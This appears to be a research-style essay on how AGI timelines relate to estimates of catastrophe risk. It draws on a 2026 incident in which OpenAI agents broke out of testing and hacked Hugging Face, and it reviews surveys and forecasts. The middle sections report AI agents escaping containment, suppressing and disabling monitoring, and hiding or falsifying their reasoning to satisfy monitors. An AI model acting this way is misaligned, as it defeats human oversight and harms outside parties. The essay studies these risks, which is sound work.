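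Others drew different lessons. In its first statement about the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that models with advanced hacking skills must help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed that AI safety needs openness and broad access. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes an alliance that grew out of Hugging Face's frustration during the attack, when it couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools when regulators might restrict them. The defensive need was real, but people could use the same event to argue both for and against limits, as pessimists about warning shots would have predicted.

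### How long the responses took

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 11 July | What it requires of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 10 | Nothing |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and new safeguards | 46 | Only what OpenAI keeps choosing to do |
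| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI, and a federal inquiry becomes public | 81 | Evidence |
| 14 October | Federal subpoenas go out, and an EU official reveals requests for information | 95 | Documents and answers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 | Nothing unless a court orders it |
| December or January | The European Commission may open formal investigations | About 150–200 | More evidence, and possibly fines |

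The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting the federal inquiry. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported it on 30 September. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that subpoenas followed two weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make executives testify. The FTC is looking for violations of American consumer protection law. It could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but that is different from deciding how capable a model may be.

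In Europe, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission now has their replies and is preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the case as the first test of the law's limits.

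*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. At least eight states had sued OpenAI earlier, but over harm to ChatGPT users rather than the hack.

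California also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the more than 80 incidents in its complaint counted as one violation, the total would be a little over $400,000, which would have little effect on OpenAI. The state may count violations in a way that makes the total much larger, but a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the penalty.

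Governments moved much faster here than Soares's argument suggests. They used laws and agencies that existed before July, so they could act faster than a campaign for a new law could. But by early December no government had used the incident to impose a binding limit on what any company may build, and the California suit could take years.

### What the companies changed

The companies' own measures came sooner and are already in force. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If a severe alert goes off, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

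Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that spots attempts to escape a test, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosure.

OpenAI's pause shows that a warning can lead a frontier developer to slow down, at least briefly, even when doing so hurts the company. In 2022, a commenter on Soares's post suggested that this might happen without any change in policy. But a company can reverse the decision when a rival gets ahead. OpenAI described its Astra model as "upcoming" in August, and Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the pause can't have held back releases for very long.

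The new safeguards may also be weaker than they look. Boone notes that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. OpenAI's August plan had relied on monitoring more than any other safeguard.

If binding rules take 18 months, rules responding to July's break-in will arrive in January 2028. That would be barely in time for an AGI at the end of 2028, and too late for the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. On their timeline, the useful responses to the 2026 warnings are companies' voluntary measures and any pressure from investigations. If AGI arrives in the 2040s instead, those early measures would be followed by many years in which governments could pass new laws or lose interest.

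### Failures that stay inside the companies

Outsiders can respond only to failures they hear about. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 of these cases, roughly a third at most. These figures come from the plaintiff, and a company would presumably be more likely to disclose its worst failures. Still, the 80% chance of discovery assumed in the earlier example looks high for failures during testing.

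The share could fall further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people about the internal debates at the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Options under discussion include keeping future frontier models for internal use and no longer training new ones.

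If a company keeps a dangerous model internal, criminals can't use it, and fewer people and systems are exposed to its mistakes. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

That break-in became public because the agents attacked another company, which detected them and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew the cause. In the same week, the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. If they had attacked only that network, the public would not have known unless OpenAI disclosed it. Better containment prevents harm to outsiders, but it also makes such incidents more likely to stay private, which removes evidence that might persuade outsiders that the models' goals are still a problem.

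If failures in the earlier model still happen at a rate of 0.5 a year but outsiders hear about only one in five, the visible rate falls to 0.1 a year. For a four-year window and an 18-month response, the chance of a useful warning drops from 71% to 22%, although the AI models are just as dangerous.

AI successes are easier for the public to see than failures. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. A company has a strong incentive to announce a result like that, but would have much less incentive to announce that the same model had disabled its monitoring. So the public might keep learning how capable the best models are while knowing less about how they behave.

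Even the company may miss failures. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors. The first step in the chain would then happen without anyone noticing.

Keeping models internal also weakens OpenAI's 2023 case for an early AGI with a slow takeoff, because people can't adjust to systems they never see. If the public sees nothing between GPT-6.2 and AGI, takeoff will look sudden to them even if it takes two years.

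Outside investigators can partly make up for this. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They say that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A critic who replied to the report still thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive, and wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash, following any sufficiently serious incident.

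Existing law may not cover internal tests. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it applies to such tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that a breakout might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the law will be weakest where companies use models they consider too dangerous to release.

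Keeping AI models for internal use would reduce the chance of a useful warning most on a short timeline. Other developers eventually build comparable models, and some release them for anyone to download, so similar faults would become public, perhaps ten months later. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, about two and a half years from July 2026, the chance of a further useful warning is 39%, assuming 0.5 failures a year and an 18-month response. A ten-month delay before each failure becomes visible cuts that chance to 8%. If AGI instead came in 2045, the same delay would make almost no difference.

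## What forecasters' own numbers show

People who expect AGI soon tend to give higher estimates of risk, but the link is weak. The most direct evidence is the February 2026 survey of 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The correlation between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25.

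The negative correlation means that respondents who gave later dates tended to give lower risks. A correlation of −1 or 1 would mean that the answers lay exactly on a straight line, and 0 would mean that no straight line helped to predict one answer from the other. Squaring the correlation gives 0.06, so differences in date account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With so few respondents, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.48 to +0.01, so the true link could be moderately strong or absent.

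A weak correlation can still mean a sizeable effect. The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of how widely they spread, was 24 percentage points. For the dates it was probably about four years, since the middle half of the answers covered five years. On those figures, a person whose date was four years earlier would on average give a risk about 6 points higher (0.25 × 24), or 1.5 points a year, which is somewhat steeper than McAleese's guess of one point. But people with the same date still disagreed widely, since taking the date into account reduces the standard deviation of the risk estimates only from 24.2 points to 23.4.

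The question's 2100 deadline explains little of the pattern, because even the latest answer for AGI was 2045. If one person gave a 2% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100, another gave 10%, and both thought AGI carried a 30% risk, their answers would be 29.4% and 27%.

The survey covered dangers other than AI. One respondent thought full extinction would most likely follow from something like a nuclear war, and several defined disempowerment in their own ways. Such differences probably weakened the correlation. Timelines were more closely related to respondents' views on where money and effort should go. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more into reducing the risk from misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in less. The second group didn't necessarily think misalignment was less likely, since they may just have thought other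 dangers were more neglected.

### Who was invited

One critic of the survey thought the organisers had chosen people who already shared a particular set of ideas and polled them after giving them memos by prominent members of the same circle. The critic guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed groups who might disagree, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half the listed groups were decently represented.

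It isn't clear which way this biases the correlation. Shared reading could strengthen it by leading people to adopt early dates and high risks together. Selective attendance could weaken it, because people with long timelines would mostly have attended only if they thought the risk was high. Those with long timelines and low risk estimates, who would have made the correlation look stronger, would be missing. The narrow range of dates also weakens the correlation.

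### Larger surveys

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much more demanding standard than AGI. The dates below come from *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results. The earlier risk figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and the last one comes from Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

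| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median risk | Outcome in the risk question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | Extremely bad |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | Extremely bad |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved thirteen years earlier, but the median risk stayed at 5%. Under McAleese's linear model, the risk would have risen by 13 percentage points. In 2022, 48% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the median would have doubled if a few more had raised their estimates from 5% to 10%.

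The two surveys are decent evidence that most researchers don't raise their risk estimates much when their timelines shorten, but they aren't conclusive, because they had different respondents and the wording of the risk question varied. In 2022 a separate question about extinction from AI also had a median answer of 5%. A median can also hide changes among the most and least worried respondents.

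Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023. He declined because he thought the questions took the existential threat for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate how worried the field is. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that nearly everyone who answered anything was asked about extinction, so the 5% doesn't come from a worried few who chose to answer those questions.

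A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much people can disagree about AI risk for reasons other than timing. Excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. Disagreement about whether AGI would arrive by 2100 can't produce a gap that large. Someone who thought AGI had only a 1% chance of arriving by then, but a 37% chance of causing extinction if it did, would still have answered 0.37%. The forecasters with the lowest estimates must have thought AGI was very unlikely to kill everyone even if it arrived.

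### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such disagreements. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

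People in the tool cluster also preferred what Field calls shorter AGI timelines. Field had asked when people *want* AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible, and someone who expects a useful tool will naturally want it sooner. Because the answers don't measure when those people expect AGI, they don't reverse the usual pairing of short timelines with higher estimates of catastrophe.

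Two other statements in the survey come closer to expected dates. Respondents rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

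The safety researchers were the most likely to think AGI is within reach of current methods and the least likely to think the risks are overstated, a familiar combination of views. But there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. The statement about AGI also mixes a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry.

Field's result suggests one way timelines and risk could be linked without either affecting the other. A person who thinks of AI as an agent may find it easier to imagine both that today's systems will soon do everything people can and that they will then be hard to stop. What people have read may matter too. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field thinks some scepticism comes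 from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read it, and respondents' opinions hardly changed when Field gave them short texts on AI risk.

### People who changed their dates

Following one person over time avoids some of these problems, because many of that person's other beliefs stay the same. The most useful figures come from Christiano, who in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

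A closer deadline can't explain that rise. AI can take over within three years only if someone builds a powerful enough system by then, so his estimate of the risk at full speed, given such an early arrival, must be at least 50%. His one-year figures support the same conclusion. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of takeover within a year at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, so if a takeover that soon would need superintelligence, the risk given its arrival is above 30%.

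Part of the increase may come from assuming that developers go at full speed, since the 22% allowed for the possibility that they would be careful. His own estimate for the next year, which also allows for that possibility, is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month and METR's finding on Anthropic as what changed Christiano's mind. Those are reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, while his reasons for thinking it would go badly are mostly about preparation. He thinks that developers' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing a dangerous system while its makers hold it back, and that nobody's risk assessment is mature enough to notice in time that things are going wrong. So Christiano does seem to infer higher risk from an earlier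 date, because he thinks security and risk assessment would not be ready.

The AI Futures Project revised its AI timelines in steps during 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had shifted by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group's timelines got only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The biggest change came in November. Each revision was based on evidence about capability, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, and the headline forecasts were dates.

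It is hard to say how far the group's risk estimates moved. Lifland's 2022 table gave a total of about 50%, and *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists him at 35% the following March. His estimate may have fallen, or the second figure may answer a narrower question. If he still held the risk column from 2022, his new dates would raise his total by no more than about ten points. Kokotajlo's estimate had less room to rise, because in 2022 he already put the risk at 90% for an AGI that arrived before 2030. In his November conversation with Erdil, he corrected Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said that humans will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially.

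Erdil has longer timelines than Kokotajlo and worries less, which fits the usual pattern. But they also disagreed about how well very powerful AIs would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of today's models is a guide to that. So even if Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's timelines, he could still be less worried than Kokotajlo.

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains why he now thinks it could come as soon as 2027. He argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems in mathematics, and that much of AI research consists of similar problems. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. His argument is only about timing, so a reader could accept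 all of it without becoming more or less worried about what AGI would do.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist whose estimate on the 2023 list is 2%, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptics agreed that two developments should make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. The mathematics is mainly evidence that AGI is near, while the breakouts and hacking are evidence about how AI behaves. Someone who took both seriously in the same summer would shorten their timeline and raise their risk estimate, even if they thought AGI's arrival date did not affect the danger.

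Evidence about AI behaviour can also lower an estimate of risk while timelines are getting shorter. In 2025, it lowered Hubinger's estimate of the danger from training on text alone. But Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

### What the correlation can show

Harford complains that people faced with too many considerations simply make up a number. Another researcher estimated a 24% chance of takeover, noticed that this was close to Christiano's figure, and guessed that the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. Careless answers would make any real link between dates and risk estimates look weaker. If, for illustration, 70% of the variation in each answer reflected settled opinion and the rest was noise, a true correlation of −0.36 would appear in a survey as −0.25.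 Dates would then still account for only about 13% of the variation in settled opinion about risk.

Even a perfect correlation between forecasters' timelines and their risk estimates wouldn't show that any of them had inferred risk from dates. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2029 and put the risk at 60%, while another expects it in 2040 and puts the risk at 10%, each believing the risk is the same whenever AGI comes. Their answers fit the usual pattern of shorter timelines accompanying higher risk estimates, but neither would change their risk estimate on learning the true date.

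A survey can also find no link between timelines and risk even when every respondent thinks earlier arrival is more dangerous. Suppose two people both believe that AGI arriving ten years earlier adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The first expects AGI in 2030, and puts the risk at 20% if it arrives then and 10% if it arrives in 2040. The second is more pessimistic about alignment but expects AGI in 2040, and puts the risk at 30% for 2030 and 20% for 2040. Both would report a 20% risk, despite expecting AGI ten years apart.

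A survey could separate these cases by asking each person to estimate the risk at several arrival dates, as in the 2022 question that Lifland answered. The answers would show how much forecasters think the date matters, though they could all be wrong.

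## Short, medium and long timelines compared

Through preparation time, the design of AGI and other factors, short timelines raise the risk of catastrophe in some ways and lower it in others, so a single estimate has to weigh these effects together. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to do this for three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. That milestone isn't quite AGI, since other kinds of work might still need people. Taylor and MacAskill wanted to help people choose which scenario to work on, which required judging how each one would probably go.

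They expect the world of 2027 to look much like today's. One of the current leading American AI companies automates its research, better software then speeds up progress sharply, and there is no binding international agreement on powerful AI. By 2035 the leader is probably still American but might be a newer company or a government project, and AI as good as today's will have had about a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

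### The risk of takeover

Taylor and MacAskill think an AI takeover is less likely in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and less likely still in 2045. They give three reasons:

- Safety researchers, donors and governments would put more resources into the problem.
- People would know more, after eight to eighteen extra years of progress in subjects such as philosophy and computer security.
- Takeoff would probably be slower. The most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to train, monitor and contain stronger ones, which is harder if the stronger ones improve very quickly.

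They think it "quite likely" that the risk is lower on longer timelines, though the argument against this that they find most convincing is that language models may be safe.

They don't estimate the probability of takeover at any of the three dates. "Quite likely" describes their confidence that the risk falls, but the risk could fall by two percentage points or by thirty. A reader who accepted their reasoning would have grounds to raise an estimate of the risk on learning that AGI was near, but wouldn't know by how much.

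The reasons also overlap. Forethought expects more resources partly because a slower takeoff would give institutions longer to react once automation began. If OpenAI was right in 2023 that takeoff would be slower on a short timeline, the third reason would favour an early date and the first would be weaker.

People also disagree about whether a slow takeoff is safer. In a 2023 discussion, *Are short timelines actually bad?*, one participant tentatively chose a long timeline with a fast takeoff as the safest combination, reasoning that a slow takeoff puts companies under more competitive pressure to release unsafe models. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would also bring warning shots and therefore better governance. The first participant expected the extra competition to matter more, but wasn't confident.

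### If humanity avoids a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill do give numbers for a separate question, which is how good the future would be if no takeover happened. They measure this by the chance of a future close to the best possible one, which they break into four probabilities. Each assumes that the earlier steps have gone well:

1. Humanity avoids an extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.
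2. It avoids other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics.
3. Enough of the people with power have values that would lead to a near-best future if they reflected carefully.
4. They do reflect carefully, and people with different values manage to reach good compromises.

For simplicity, the authors treat anything else that a near-best future requires as equally likely at all three dates.

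| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Careful reflection and compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
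| Product given in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. With that corrected, Taylor's 2035 figure is 75% higher than the 2045 figure, instead of 93% higher. The 2035 figure is still the highest and the 2045 figure is still the lowest.

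MacAskill's products are about a quarter as large as Taylor's, mostly because he takes seriously the possibility that very few people have good enough values. Both rank 2035 first, but their agreement is weak evidence because they used the same four factors and influenced each other's reasoning.

The drop from 0.27 to 0.16 between 2035 and 2045 is no reason to think AI catastrophe more likely at the later date, because most of the failures in this estimate, such as rule by a tiny group, would not be AI catastrophes. The drop does matter when comparing the dates overall. On Taylor's recalculated figures, 2045 is better than 2027 only if humanity is at least 34% more likely to avoid a takeover. For example, if the risk of takeover were 40% for 2027, it would have to be below about 20% for 2045.

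### Why 2035 comes out best

Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power shows how a medium timeline can be better than a short or long one. The reasoning depends on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world, and on whether a tiny group then takes control.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China dominates, and a tiny group takes control | 10% × 50% = 5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
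| The United States dominates, and a tiny group takes control | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 35% × 7% = 2.5% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The risk from the United States falls with longer timelines, because the country becomes less likely to dominate and a slower takeoff gives people a better chance to stop a coup. The risk from China rises, and the combined risk is lowest in 2035. For 2045, these inputs imply a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, slightly below the 75% that Taylor used.

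If China instead had a 10% chance of dominating at every date, and the United States gained whatever China lost, the totals would be about 24%, 13% and 10%, so this factor would improve steadily with time. Taylor's last two factors also get worse between 2035 and 2045, partly because of China. If they also stayed at their 2035 levels, 2045 would come out very slightly ahead, at 0.305 against 0.300. But Taylor also worries that on long timelines AI will spread ideas that corrupt people's values, which could happen whichever country led.

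The lead of 2035 over 2027 is also uncertain. If the last two factors were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the lead would shrink from 31% to 4% on Taylor's figures and from 56% to 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls the numbers for both factors "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the last one.

The authors initially thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. Working through the numbers made them much less sure, largely because they hadn't appreciated how much more likely China was to dominate on a long timeline. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first.

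### Testing the guesses about China

One commenter thought Forethought had hardly explained why the United States would lose its lead. Forethought's reasons are that China may learn to make advanced chips without foreign help, and that a later takeoff would probably depend more on making chips, which would favor China because it can expand industry quickly.

China is far behind on chips today. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the American market leader. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Chinese models trail by only months, though Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. A Chinese decisive advantage in 2027 therefore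 looks unlikely, as both authors assume.

The longer forecasts depend heavily on the machines that make the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has built these machines commercially. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China might catch up. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and large-scale production of the relevant chips began 23 years later, in 2020. If China's effort takes equally long, it will succeed in 2038 if it began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. A second method matches China's 2025 prototype to ASML machines from 2006 or 2008, which gives a date between 2037 and 2039.

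One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China knows which of ASML's methods worked, has hired some former ASML staff, and will have AI to help with the engineering. But its suppliers are less experienced, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines. On the central estimate, China would still lack commercial EUV machines in 2035 but have them by 2045. If so, Taylor's 30% for China in 2035 may be too high, and lowering it would strengthen the case for 2035.

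China could be stronger by then. The same forecast predicts that by the mid-2030s China will have less advanced machines that can make large numbers of older-style AI chips. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that China may also have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

### Risk that falls and then rises

Forethought expects takeover risk to keep falling as timelines lengthen, but the risk could instead be lowest at a middle date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe from a language-model AGI from 30% in 2028 to 20% in 2035 and 16% in 2045, and that an AGI of any other design is 15 percentage points riskier. If the chance that AGI has another design is 10% in 2028, 20% in 2035 and 60% in 2045, the overall risk is 31.5%, 23% and 25%.

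A shorter timeline can then lower or raise the estimate of catastrophe, depending on the dates involved. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 and learned that it would come in 2035 should lower their estimate by 2 points, while someone who expected it in 2035 and learned that it would come in 2028 should raise theirs by 8.5 points.

Risk could also be highest for medium timelines. If alignment depends on successive research steps that take 25 years in total, delaying AGI from 2028 to 2035 wouldn't leave enough time to finish them, but it might bring in more competitors. AGI would then be more dangerous in 2035 than in 2028, while AGI in 2055 might be much safer than either because the research could be finished by then.

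Most people start with a range of possible dates rather than a single expected one. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. In the first example, someone who gave 2028 a 20% chance, 2035 a 35% chance and 2045 a 45% chance would start with an average risk estimate of 25.6%. Learning that the date was 2028 would raise that estimate by about 6 points, and learning that it was 2035 would lower it by about 3.

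### Compared with ten years or thirty

How much it matters which country leads also depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A participant in *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought that keeping China out of the lead was an important advantage of early AGI if the alternative was 30 years away, but not if it was 10. The EUV forecast supports this distinction. Hadshar and Lintz's argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* relied partly on the frontier developers all being Western, an advantage that would be much more secure in 2035 than in 2055.

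The table lists the main assumptions behind each view. For each factor, the last column gives the later date at which it is likely to make the biggest difference compared with 2028.

| What changes with the date | Early arrival is safer if | Early arrival is more dangerous if | Matters most against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Most useful work happens during takeoff, and haste now makes takeoff longer | Earlier research and laws lower the risk | 2035 and 2045 |
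| Design of AGI | Language models are safer than what replaces them | Later designs are easier to control | 2045 |
| Speed of takeoff | Scarce chips slow it down | Better software can drive it without more chips | 2035 and 2045 |
| Developers and countries | Today's leaders are more careful than their successors | Today's leaders race, and need more time to agree | 2045 |
| Warning shots | Progress slows after the first serious failures | Governments have too little time to respond | 2035 |
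| Other dangers | War or engineered pandemics become much more likely during the wait | Such dangers stay small, so waiting adds little risk | 2045 |

A single assumption can outweigh all the others, so counting the rows on each side wouldn't settle the matter. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff can be fast. Humanity's chance of survival there is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the second, alignment is merely tricky and unused computing power is the main danger. The chance there is 50% if companies speed up and 5% if they don't. On average, speeding up gives a 25% chance of survival, compared with 3% for not speeding up, but almost all of that advantage comes from the invented 50%.

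How clearly a shorter timeline justifies more worry also depends on the date someone previously expected. If the first few extra years of preparation and warning help most, AGI in 2035 would already have much of the benefit of a longer wait. It would also keep many of the supposed advantages of an early date, since it could still be a language model from a Western company. So someone who had expected AGI in the mid-2030s and now expects it in 2028 has a clearer reason to raise their estimate of catastrophe than someone who had expected it in the late 2040s, even though the second person's timeline has shortened by more.
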